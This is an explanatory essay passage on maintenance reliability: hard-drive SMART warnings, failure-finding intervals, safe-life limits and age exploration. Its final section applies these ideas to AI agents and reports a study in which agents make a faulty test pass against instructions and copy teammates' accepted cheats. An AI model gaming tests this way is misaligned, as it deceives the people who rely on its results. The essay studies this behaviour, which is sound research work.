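Nearly all hard drives count their own errors under the SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology) standard. Google collected these counts from more than 100,000 drives between December 2005 and August 2006, taking readings every few minutes. Four of the counts were strongly associated with failure. In the table, *sector* means a small area of the disk's surface.

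| Signal | What the drive has recorded | Share of drives with it | Risk of failure within 60 days, compared with drives without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan error | A fault found while checking its own surface | Under 2% | 39 times |
| Reallocation | A damaged sector replaced by a spare | About 9% | Over 14 times |
| Offline reallocation | The same, after a background check | About 4% | Over 21 times |
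| Probational count | A suspect sector under observation | About 2% | 16 times |

In each case, a single count was enough to raise the risk this much. Unlike the results on age, these results did not change significantly when Pinheiro and colleagues adjusted for drive model. The researchers could therefore conclude much more about the value of warning signs in this fleet than about the effect of age.

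Over 56% of the failed drives, however, had a zero count on all four signals. Excluding temperature, more than 36% had a zero count on every SMART signal. Google had hoped to build a model to predict individual failures, but the researchers concluded that SMART data alone were unlikely to be enough. A useful model would catch fewer failures than these figures allow, because it would also have to avoid too many false alarms.

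More frequent inspection would not help with the silent failures, because Google's computers were already reading the counters every few minutes and the counters stayed at zero. A different kind of measurement might still find a warning, and Pinheiro and colleagues suggest looking at unusual performance as well. The 36% therefore covers drives that failed without a SMART signal, and the share that failed with no detectable sign of any kind may have been smaller.

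Backblaze's *What SMART Stats Tell Us About Hard Drives* reports that 76.7% of its failed drives had a count above zero on at least one of five signals. The other 23.3% failed without warning from any of the five. The figure dates from when the fleet had 67,814 drives, about a fifth of its present size.

Backblaze's figure is also partly circular. *Hard Drive SMART Stats* explains that the company counts a drive as failed if it has stopped working or shown evidence of failing soon, and that this evidence includes the same five signals. Some drives therefore count as failures because they gave a warning. If half of the recorded failures were drives removed for this reason, the other half would contain all the drives without a signal, and only about 53% of that half would have given warning. The true proportion of such removals is unknown, so the correction could be larger or smaller. Google's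 figures don't have this problem, because its repair staff were not using the signals to diagnose drives at the time.

Backblaze's definition of failure still has this overlap. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Backblaze writes that it replaces drives mainly because of read errors they cannot correct, and such errors also appear in the SMART counts. A failure rate can also rise without any drive breaking down. One Toshiba model's rate reached 16.95% a year that quarter because staff had pulled some of its drives for software updates and the system recorded them as failed.

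Processor and memory failures may leave less for an inspector to find. In the supercomputer that Schroeder and Gibson studied, processors caused 44% of the outages attributed to hardware, memory 29% and hard drives 16%. Many of the processor and memory outages happened because the data had more errors than the machine's error-correcting code could repair, and a reboot restored service. By contrast, about 90% of the drive problems ended with a replacement. If a reboot clears a fault, there may be no damaged part to detect beforehand. Smaller errors that the code corrected might have given some warning, but the study was about replacements and did not test this.

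### False alarms

A drive with a scan error is 39 times as likely to fail within 60 days as a drive without one. If drives without scan errors fail at 3% a year, about 0.5% of them fail in 60 days. Multiplying that by 39 gives about 19%, so about four out of five drives with a scan error would still be working two months later.

Google's records fit that rough calculation. A little over 70% of drives survived for eight months after their first scan error, and about 85% did so after their first reallocation. The length of the warning also varied. Young drives tended either to fail soon after the first scan error or to keep working, while older drives continued to fail throughout the eight months. The signal therefore poorly meets Nowlan and Heap's condition that the time from potential failure to functional failure should be reasonably consistent.

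At Backblaze, 4.2% of working drives, or about 2,850 in a fleet of 67,814, had at least one of the five signals. If 2% of the fleet failed in a year, about 1,360 drives would fail, and about 1,040 of those would have shown a signal. That is far fewer than the 2,850 working drives with a signal at any moment. Some of those working drives would fail later, but a manager who replaced all of them at once would discard many good ones.

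An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but will then miss more failures. Pinheiro and colleagues describe earlier attempts to predict failures in groups of up to 3,744 drives. These attempts caught as many as 30% of failures while wrongly flagging about 0.2% of drives. Even at that rate, between 20 and 43 good drives would have received a false alarm for every 100 that failed.

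How quickly errors accumulate may help to tell failing drives from working ones. In Backblaze's example, a drive that records 20 uncorrectable errors in one day may be more worrying than one that records 60 over five years. A count of how often the recording head strays from its normal height was above zero in 47.0% of the company's failed drives and 16.4% of its working ones, which makes it a poor signal by itself. But these errors were spread over a long period in most of the working drives, while in many failed drives they came close together. When Backblaze reported this, it was still looking for an error rate that would serve as a useful threshold.

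Even a signal with many false alarms can be much more useful than age. If an operator replaced 100 Google drives at their first scan error, nearly 30 of them would otherwise have failed within eight months, while about one of the new drives would fail in that time. That is roughly 3.5 replacements for each failure avoided. If Backblaze instead replaced 100 drives from its models averaging over five years old with drives as reliable as its youngest group, expected failures over eight months would drop from about 1.8 to 0.7, which is about 87 replacements for each failure avoided.

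The two fleets are almost twenty years apart and the comparison is rough, but differences between them are unlikely to fully explain a gap of about 25 times. But fewer than 2% of Google's drives ever showed a scan error, which limits its use as a warning. More than half of the drives that failed showed none of the four strong signals, so most failures would still come without warning if drives were replaced at the first signal.

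## What maintainers do when a failure gives no usable warning

How maintainers handle a failure they cannot foresee depends mainly on its consequences, so in reliability-centered maintenance they determine those consequences before considering any task. A data center can tolerate hard drives that fail without warning because it keeps copies of the data on other drives, but an airliner has no backup if a wing fails.

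### Consequences before tasks

MSG-2, the airline procedure of 1970, began by asking about safety. Later versions begin by asking whether anyone would notice the failure. In its 2016 manual, Naval Air Systems Command has analysts answer three questions about each failure mode:

1. Will the operators notice the failure during their normal duties, even if nothing else goes wrong?
2. Could the failure by itself harm people or breach an environmental rule?
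3. If the operators would not notice it, could it do such harm in combination with a second failure or event?

The answers put the failure mode in one of four groups, which allow different remedies.

| | Threatens people or the environment | Affects only cost or operations |
|---|---|---|
| Operators notice it | On-condition inspection, age limit, or redesign or another change | The same, or no scheduled task |
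| Operators do not notice it | On-condition inspection, age limit, check that the item still works, or redesign or another change | The same, or no scheduled task |

A *hidden function* is one whose loss the operators would not notice in normal use. The Navy counts a failure as hidden if a crew member would have to remove a panel to discover it. The failure of an ejection seat is also hidden, unless a built-in test reports it, because the pilot would otherwise discover it only on pulling the handle.

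A task must also be applicable and effective. U.S. Army Materiel Command's *Guide to Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1985) explains that applicability depends on the item's characteristics, and effectiveness on the consequences the task is meant to prevent. Monthly vibration checks are applicable to a bearing that gives six months' warning but not to one that gives ten minutes' warning. If the bearing's failure costs only money, the checks are effective when they cost less than the failures they prevent. If the failure could kill someone, the checks are effective only when they reduce the risk to a level the owner has decided to accept, whatever they cost.

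When several tasks would work, on-condition inspection is usually the best choice. Mechanics can often do it while the machine is running, and each unit stays in service for most of its useful life. Naval Air Systems Command adds that inspection normally disturbs the equipment least, so it is less likely to cause new faults.

Answering the question about safety requires judgment, because the Navy counts a failure as a safety matter only if it has an "unacceptable probability" of killing or severely injuring someone. If the answer is wrong, as Boeing's was about the MD-11 bearings, no later step in the procedure corrects it.

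### One pump in several situations

In the paper published on Reliabilityweb, Moubray uses a water pump to show how the remedy depends on the setting. The pump can deliver 400 liters a minute into a tank from which a factory draws 300. It has functionally failed only when it delivers less than 300 liters a minute, so a worn pump that delivers 350 has not failed.

Suppose the pump's bearing seizes. The operators find out when the tank falls to its low-level switch, with 2.5 hours of water left. Replacing the bearing takes four hours, so the factory has no water for an hour and a half. If an on-condition inspection, such as a vibration check, reveals the damage beforehand, the operators can fill the tank, which then holds five hours of water, and replace the bearing without interrupting the supply.

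Another part of the same pump might need an age limit. Moubray lists impellers, the rotating parts that push the water, among the components that tend to wear out. If most impellers last two years and then start failing rapidly, and nobody has a practical way to measure their wear, the factory can discard each one after perhaps 20 months. If a workshop can restore an impeller's original resistance to failure, the factory can have it reworked instead.

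Suppose the factory has a second pump on standby. When the first fails, the operators switch to the second, and the failure costs only the repair. Unless a seizure would damage other parts, the factory can reasonably choose to schedule no maintenance task for the first pump and let it run until it fails.

The standby pump needs different treatment, although it may be identical to the first pump. If a mechanic borrows a part from it and forgets to replace it, nobody will know until the first pump stops. Maintainers therefore use *failure-finding*, a scheduled check that a hidden function still works. Here, the operators run the standby pump from time to time.

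Suppose a single pump cools a chemical reactor that could explode without water. If the pump's bearing gives ten minutes' warning and has no wear-out age, neither inspecting the bearing nor replacing it at a set age will make the pump safe. The owner has to change the design, perhaps by adding a standby pump. The standby makes the first pump's failure much less dangerous, though no less likely. The owner must then test the standby regularly, because the plant's safety now depends on a hidden function, one that can fail without anyone noticing.

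### Compulsory redesign and the use of redundancy

Redesign is required only for the reactor pump because the other owners can choose to accept the failure. If a failure costs $5,000 and no task would prevent it for less, paying for the repair is sensible. But if the failure has an unacceptable chance of killing someone and no scheduled task reduces that risk enough, the owner has to change the equipment or the way people use it. Naval Air Systems Command also considers new procedures and training, and Moubray accepts that in extreme cases an owner may have to abandon the process.

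When a failure affects only cost, Moubray advises owners to try better maintenance before redesign. A modification usually takes between six months and three years, according to the paper on Reliabilityweb, and it may not solve the problem. This delay is a serious problem when a failure threatens safety, because the existing machines remain dangerous until the new design arrives. The owner may have to restrict or stop their use.

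Aircraft designers avoid much of this difficulty by building in *redundancy*, or more than one way to perform a function. Suppose an airliner has three independent hydraulic systems, any one of which is enough to control it, and each fails once in 10,000 hours on average. On a two-hour flight, the chance that a given system fails is one in 5,000, and the chance that all three fail is one in 5,000³, or one in 125 billion. The crew can fly on safely after losing one system, and mechanics can repair it after landing.

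That is why most items on a modern airliner can run until they fail. But the airline has to learn of each failure and repair it, and redundancy can hide a failure from the crew. If one of the three systems has already failed unnoticed, the chance of losing the other two on the next flight is one in 25 million, which is 5,000 times the chance of losing all three when all are working.

In the paper on Reliabilityweb, Moubray estimates that up to 40% of the failure modes in a modern industrial system are hidden and that 80% of those usually need failure-finding, which would be up to 32% of all failure modes. He writes that most older maintenance programs covered fewer than a third of a plant's protective devices. Staff knew of another third but ignored them, and often nobody knew that the rest existed. Moubray gives no counts to support these figures or his estimate for condition monitoring.

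### How often to check a hidden function

Suppose a fire detector has a mean life of 50 years and fails at a constant rate, and a mechanic tests it once a year. The chance that it fails during any one year is about 2%. On average, a failed detector has been dead for half a year when the mechanic finds it. The detector is therefore out of order about 2% × ½ = 1% of the time. For a mean life of M and a gap of T between tests, the general approximation is

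share of time out of order ≈ T / (2M),

provided T is much shorter than M.

If a fire breaks out once a century on average, the chance of a fire in any year is 1%. The chance that the detector is dead when the fire starts is also 1%, so a fire starts while the detector is dead about once in 10,000 years. The table gives results for other gaps, using the exact formula.

| Gap between tests | Share of time the detector is dead | Average time between undetected fires |
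|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.4% | 1,100 years |
| 5 years | 4.8% | 2,100 years |
| 1 year | 1.0% | 10,000 years |
| 1 month | 0.08% | 120,000 years |

An owner can also use the same arithmetic to work backward from an acceptable frequency of undetected fires to a test interval. Limiting them to one in 50,000 years would require testing the detector about every ten weeks. Somebody first has to decide what frequency is acceptable, and Moubray reports that persuading senior managers to do this is one of the hardest parts of the job.

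Naval Air Systems Command uses a slightly different formula, which multiplies the probability of the hidden failure during the test interval by the probability of the second event during the same interval. For the yearly test, that gives about 2% × 1%, or one in 5,000. This is twice the earlier result and errs on the side of safety, because it includes years in which the fire comes first and the detector fails later. To meet a target of one undetected fire in 10,000 years, the Navy's formula would require a test every six months instead of every year.

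Both calculations assume that the fire and the detector's failure are independent. Suppose that in one fire out of 20, the electrical fault that starts the fire also cuts power to the detector. An undetected fire then happens about once in 1,700 years under yearly testing, instead of once in 10,000. Monthly testing would improve that only to about once in 2,000 years, because the detector would still pass every test and then lose power in the fire. A backup battery would help much more, because it would keep the detector running when the fault cuts its power.

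Engineers call a single event that disables several items a *common cause*. Such an event can make redundancy much less valuable than multiplying the separate failure probabilities suggests. For example, the three hydraulic systems would not be independent if their pipes ran side by side and one broken engine part could cut them all. On the MD-11, a broken bearing could cause both engine-mount lugs to fail.

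Tests can cause failures too. If one test in 200 leaves the fire detector switched off until the next test, the detector will be off for an extra 0.5% of the time, regardless of how often it is tested. With monthly testing, it would then not be working about 0.6% of the time instead of 0.08%, so better test procedures would help more than testing weekly.

### Safe-life limits

Some parts have no backup, and their failure could be fatal. If such a part gives no usable warning but wears out, maintainers can discard it at a *safe-life limit*, an age at which the chance of failure is still acceptably low. The pump impeller's 20-month limit is economic, and the factory can adjust it as it learns from failures. Engineers find a safe-life limit by testing parts to failure in a laboratory, because learning from failures in service could kill people.

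Naval Air Systems Command describes tests in which engineers load a full-scale aircraft structure repeatedly until it fails. If cracks appear unexpectedly in service, engineers may also test small metal samples to find out how long cracks take to start. They then set the age limit at or below that age, with a safety factor to allow for differences between parts and conditions.

The safety factor has to be large because parts vary in how long they last. Suppose half of all test parts crack before 100,000 flights, and about two-thirds crack between 70,000 and 142,000. If the lives follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for metal fatigue, about one part in 42 would still crack before reaching a limit of 50,000 flights. A limit of 25,000 flights would reduce that to about one in 27,000, but the airline would be throwing away parts with three-quarters of their typical life left.

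The figure of one in 27,000 is less certain than it looks because engineers may have tested only ten parts to failure, which is enough to estimate the typical life but not to observe the rare weak part. Tests also reproduce only the damage that engineers think to include.

### Resnikoff's contradiction

Safe-life limits depend on laboratory tests partly because good maintenance prevents the failures that would provide data from service. The mathematician H. L. Resnikoff made this argument in 1978, in a passage reproduced on Reliabilityweb. Designers of a maintenance program most need information about critical failures, but some of those failures would kill people, so collecting it is "in principle unacceptable and is evidence of the failure of the maintenance program". Resnikoff concluded that designers must write the program without this information.

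Nowlan and Heap had the same difficulty with age curves. Drawing one takes data from many failures, but the operator has to act after the first serious failure to prevent another. Failure statistics therefore cannot supply the age limits that matter most for safety. Moubray adds that owners let minor failures happen, so records of them are plentiful, but an age limit based on those records is unlikely to save much money.

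A method in the manual from Naval Air Systems Command illustrates the contradiction in numbers. It estimates the P-F interval from the results of past inspections. If mechanics inspect at intervals of I, find an existing fault with probability q, and catch a share E of all failures in advance, then

P-F interval = I × ln(1 − E) / ln(1 − q).

Suppose mechanics inspect every 500 hours with q = 0.8 and have found 96 failing units in time and missed four. E is then 0.96, and the formula gives a P-F interval of 1,000 hours. If they had missed none, E would be 1 and the formula would give no finite answer. The engineers would know only that the warning time was probably longer than a 500-hour inspection interval requires.

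Despite the contradiction, engineers can still get data by breaking parts on a test rig, studying the same part in a machine where its failure is harmless, or recording potential failures that mechanics find in time. Resnikoff's argument applies to the final disaster, and it adds to the value of earlier signs, like the MD-11 bearings that broke before the Louisville crash.

### Age exploration

The 1978 report recommended starting with short intervals, because nobody yet knew how reliability would change with age, and revising them as evidence came in. Nowlan and Heap called this *age exploration*, the planned study of how items behave as they get older. The U.S. Army Materiel Command applied the idea to weapons. Analysts plan the study while they write the first maintenance program, begin it during testing and continue it once the equipment is in service.

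An airline might begin by inspecting the structure of the first ten aircraft to reach 5,000 hours. If all ten are sound, the airline can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of such aircraft have detectable damage at that age. With 60 sound aircraft, the figure falls to about 5%. Even with ten, the airline can reasonably extend the interval a little and inspect the oldest aircraft again, because the inspectors are looking for small cracks that may take thousands of hours to become dangerous. Ten aircraft would be poor evidence if the inspectors were looking for damage that was already dangerous, such as a broken wing.

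Age exploration works less well when a part shows no sign of damage before it fails, because the first evidence that a safe-life limit was too long might be an accident. Engineers can still test the parts that airlines discard at the limit to find out how much life they had left, and extend the limit if the margin is consistently large.

In section 12.2 of their report, Nowlan and Heap discuss failures that are supposed to be extremely improbable. Aviation regulators usually take this to mean no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 1.5 million hours a year, so it would need 667 years to reach a billion. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was no higher than one in a billion, its operator would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 2,000 years.

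A failure-free record also provides little information about aging. If the risk had grown a hundredfold, to one in ten million hours, this fleet would still average only one failure in about seven years. An airline that waited for the failure rate to rise would probably learn of the problem from a crash. For this kind of failure, the condition of the oldest aircraft is much more informative than the number of accidents so far.

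### The savings claimed, and the evidence on safety

Nowlan and Heap illustrated the savings with two comparisons between aircraft designed under the old policy and the new one.

| Comparison | Older policy | Newer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Items on scheduled overhaul in the first program | 339 (DC-8) | 7 (DC-10) |
| Labor on major structural inspections before the interval reached 20,000 hours | Over 4 million hours (DC-8) | 66,000 hours (747) |

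Overhauls fell by about 98%, and labor fell by a factor of at least 60, even though the 747 was a much larger aircraft. Starting with a few of the oldest aircraft instead of inspecting the whole fleet would save a great deal of labor.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the method, because the DC-10 and 747 were newer designs whose manufacturers had learned from the DC-8's problems. Airlines also had to inspect many of the items they no longer overhauled, so the fall from 339 to seven overstates the reduction in total work. United employees chose the examples for a report recommending their own method. Even so, design differences are unlikely to explain so large a change, because the new procedure deliberately removed age limits wherever analysts found no evidence for them.

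U.S. Army Materiel Command asserts in its guide's foreword that the airlines achieved major cost reductions "with no degradation in reliability or safety". The foreword includes no figures, and the Army was introducing the method at the time, so the statement adds little independent evidence that flying stayed as safe.

Airline accident rates have fallen greatly since the 1960s, which makes it hard to argue that abandoning routine overhaul was a disaster. But the decline doesn't show that the new method improved safety, because engines, navigation, weather forecasting and pilot training all improved too. Accident rates might have fallen just as much, or slightly more, under another maintenance policy.

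Accidents are also too rare for analysts to detect a moderate effect quickly. Suppose an industry makes five million flights a year and has one fatal accident per million flights, and mechanical failure causes a tenth of those accidents. If a new maintenance policy doubled the mechanical accidents, they would rise from one every two years to one a year. Even an analyst who identified every one would need about 24 years of data from before the change and 24 from after it to be reasonably sure of the difference.

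Less serious failures are more common, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. At United's standard of 0.3 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, an airline flying a million engine hours a year would expect 300 shutdowns. An increase of a fifth, to 360, would probably be noticeable within a year. United's trials of longer overhaul intervals are therefore better evidence than the accident totals, although the trials could still miss a small increase in very rare failures.

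## Whether the failures of AI systems follow age, task length or neither

Training an AI model sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and ordinary use does not change them. A copy that has answered a billion questions is identical to one that has answered none, so a model cannot wear as a tire or a bearing does. Its failures could still become more common with some other equivalent of age, and researchers have measured them against the time since training, the length of a task and the length of a conversation.

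### Time since training

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard kinds of prediction model, from linear regression to a neural network, on 32 datasets. The models predicted the weather in Basel, waiting times at a hospital, flight delays at US airports and share prices. The researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, they picked a random date, trained a model on data from the year before, and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided the later error by the error just after training.

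Accuracy declined with time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and data. In some cases the error grew slowly, and in others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network predicted well for about a year before it began to fail, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate. Some models kept much the same typical error but became more erratic.

The 91% is the share of combinations that declined and does not show how large the declines were. Vela and colleagues also chose data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first, so the figure may not hold for AI models in general.

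In all these cases, an unchanged model went wrong because the world changed, just as a printed bus timetable goes wrong when departure times change.

Later studies find decline in some settings and not in others. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Over 52 weeks, its score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A version retrained every quarter did consistently better over the same year, so the cause was probably old training data rather than harder questions. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports a similar gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month, and the gap widened over time.

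Retraining does not always stop the decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four periods. Their F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained detectors scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the one that was not retrained, but they declined too. Scores dropped most between the second and third periods, when fraud fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases. Rarer fraud means a larger share of false alarms even from an unchanged detector, but a one-tenth drop in the fraud rate is too small to explain a fall of a quarter in the F1 score.

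*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no general decline in the accuracy of forecasts of processor and memory use across 16 series. The error for one machine jumped in the first weeks but, unlike wear in a bearing, it fell when the machine's workload again resembled the training data.

The slow declines look like pattern C, the steady rise, and the neural network that failed after a year looks like pattern B, with its late wear-out. But United's curves show the chance that a surviving unit fails, whereas these studies track the average error of a model that keeps running. Identical copies of a model doing the same work also encounter a change in the world at the same time, so a thousand copies provide little more evidence about aging than one does, unlike a thousand pumps. Retraining is also not quite an overhaul, because it fits the model to newer data instead of restoring its original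 state.

### Length of a task

An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. The research organization METR gives agents software tasks and estimates how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's *50% time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) warns that this measures human labor, not how long an agent can work independently.

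In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute of human time. If T is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T).

Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of small ones, any of which can spoil the whole. An agent that gets through each minute's work 98.85% of the time gets through sixty minutes' work about half the time, which gives it a one-hour horizon. Its success rate falls to 25% at two hours, because it has to get through two such hours in a row. At nine minutes, its success rate is about 90% (0.5 to the power 0.15).

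This would be pattern E, the same hazard at every age. Ord judged by eye that the curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. But a constant hazard predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon 59, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80% horizons of the models it covers at a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard predicts.

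Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, which can be written as

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values would mean with a one-hour horizon.

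| Task length | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 (typical agent) | Success if k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 90% | 80% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Taken at face value, this is the falling hazard of infant mortality, as in the early part of pattern F. An agent that gets through the start of a task without failing would be increasingly likely to finish it.

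However, quirks in the data can produce the same curve. METR (2026), in a note on its modeling assumptions, found that agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When its analyst altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The human times are also rough, with about one in five individual timings wrong by more than a factor of three.

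Differences between tasks are a more basic problem. Ord noted in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks could make the hazard appear to fall, as pooling different aircraft did in Proschan's air-conditioning records. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with each task having a constant or even rising hazard. METR could not settle the matter by adding more tasks of the same kind.

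Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant. Suppose an agent tries a 30-minute task twice. If the hazard is constant, two successes are as likely as one success on a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the hazard rises during a task, the second half of the 60-minute task is riskier than a fresh start, so two successes at 30 minutes are as likely as one success on a task shorter than 60 minutes. For GPT-5, in the older of METR's two data releases, Zhao's estimate implies that this equivalent length is about 37 minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly 33 to 44.

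In that release, attempts at separate times suggested a rising hazard for all five of the most capable agents. In the newer release, the same test suggested a rise for only three of the five agents with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading agents showed a clear rise. No agent showed a clear fall in either release. The evidence for infant mortality is therefore weak, and the evidence for a rise, which would resemble pattern C, depends on which data the analyst uses.

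Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because longer tasks may also contain harder work. Zhao has to assume that a long task is like a short one carried on for longer, but METR's data never include the same task at several lengths.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that point. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Zhao, the same analysis found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had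 been independent. Much of the risk of failure therefore seems to depend on the particular task, not just its length.

### Errors that lead to more errors

METR's scores record whether an agent succeeded, but not when it went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined individual steps. In software engineering tasks, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In tasks that involved operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

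If the software percentages held throughout a run, the chance of a wrong step would start at 3%, reach 4.1% at the second step and level off at about 4.8% by the fifth or sixth. This quick rise to a plateau matches pattern D. But the plateau is an average across agents that have just made a mistake and agents that have not, and the former are more than 13 times as likely to get the next step wrong, however many steps they have taken.

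Some of this difference may arise because hard tasks cause mistakes at every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, after controlling for the model and the task, one departure from the usual sequence of actions was still associated with a 22.7-point increase in the chance of another at the next action. This is smaller than the raw gap of about 37 points in software engineering, though the two studies measure different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports that early predictions of which run of a given task would fail were little better than chance.

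*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term "self-conditioning" for errors that lead to further errors. From written explanations of failed runs, it estimates that the share of failures resembling this process was about 20% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of simulated household tasks. These estimates rest on subjective judgments about which steps were wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

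The agent's earlier errors resemble a damaged part that puts extra load on its neighbors, as the broken bearing race did on the MD-11. But these errors are in the text the agent has already written, so a new run with the same weights starts without them.

### Length of a conversation

Conversations allow a more direct survival analysis, because researchers can record the turn at which a model first fails. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, questioned nine language models and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then pressed each model with up to eight hostile follow-ups, such as a false appeal to expert opinion, and counted the first wrong answer as the failure. The data covered 36,951 turns.

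In their test of a warning system, 88 of 140 conversations failed, on average at turn 5.7. If the hazard had been constant, 88 failures in eight turns would have come at turn 3.9 on average. The hazard therefore seems to have risen during the conversation, as in pattern C or the end of pattern B. Eight turns are too few to tell those patterns apart, and the hazard may have risen only because the later follow-ups were harder to resist.

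Li and colleagues also measured *drift*, the change in meaning from one prompt to the next. A sudden change sharply raised the hazard, by an estimated factor of 4.7 for GPT-4o. Accumulated drift appeared to lower it, which the researchers interpreted as the models adapting to a changing conversation.

That interpretation is doubtful. A conversation must last a long time to accumulate a lot of drift, so survival may have caused the drift rather than the reverse. Even among conversations that had reached the same turn, those with the most past drift might have involved sturdier models or easier questions. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated drift had a median survival of 4.2 turns, against 7.8 or more for those classed as low-risk, so gradual drift has not reliably predicted survival in either direction.

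Li and colleagues built a monitor that combined drift with prompt length, subject, difficulty and the identity of the model, and it did better than a simple threshold on drift. It raised an alert before failure in 76% of the failing conversations, with a median of two turns' notice, and raised false alarms in 19% of those that never failed. The threshold caught 62% of the failing conversations and raised false alarms in 32% of the others.

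The failure curve was different in a setting without direct attacks. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, 17.6% of agents gave way, and the rate at the start was 6.2%. If 6.2% gave way at the first step, then on average only about 0.7% of the remaining agents gave way at each later step.

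The average hazard could have fallen even if no agent became less likely to fail as it ran, because the total mixes eight models and 64 sets of instructions, and some models failed mainly at the beginning. The resemblance to infant mortality may therefore come from the mixing.

The agents' explanations changed too. In the first six steps, 42.6% of the agents that gave in cited impulse or craving. In the last six, 19.7% cited fatigue or boredom. This is poor evidence that models tire, because their weights stay the same throughout and the explanations also varied with the role an agent was assigned. Agents told to be children cited craving in 53.8% of cases, while those playing older people mostly weighed costs and benefits.

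### A change of circumstances

An agent's behavior can also change abruptly when time since training and task length stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass every test. Vaid forbade them to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

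When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The 94% comes from live teams, where a problem that led one agent to cheat might also have led the next to cheat. Vaid therefore planted records in later experiments, so that agents facing the same problems saw different histories. A record of one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in another OpenAI model. The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because Vaid told the teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When Vaid told single agents the same thing and gave them an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated.

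No measure of age could have predicted these jumps, because the agents being compared had the same weights and the same kind of task but had read different things. Imagined as a plot of cheating against months since training, the rate would stay at about 13% every month if one agent in ten worked from a record containing an accepted cheat, given Vaid's rates of 94% with such a record and 4% without. If a cheat then reached the records of half the agents, the rate would jump to 49%, and an engineer could not have predicted this from the earlier curve.

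A failure rate that rises over time can look like aging when the cause is contact with other agents. Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, much like pattern C. But 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

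A fresh start also removed most of the effect within a single team. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 32% of the time after seeing an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

The size of the effect in other settings is uncertain because Vaid used one model for most of the experiments, planted the first cheat in most of them, and tested only programming problems with a faulty test. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

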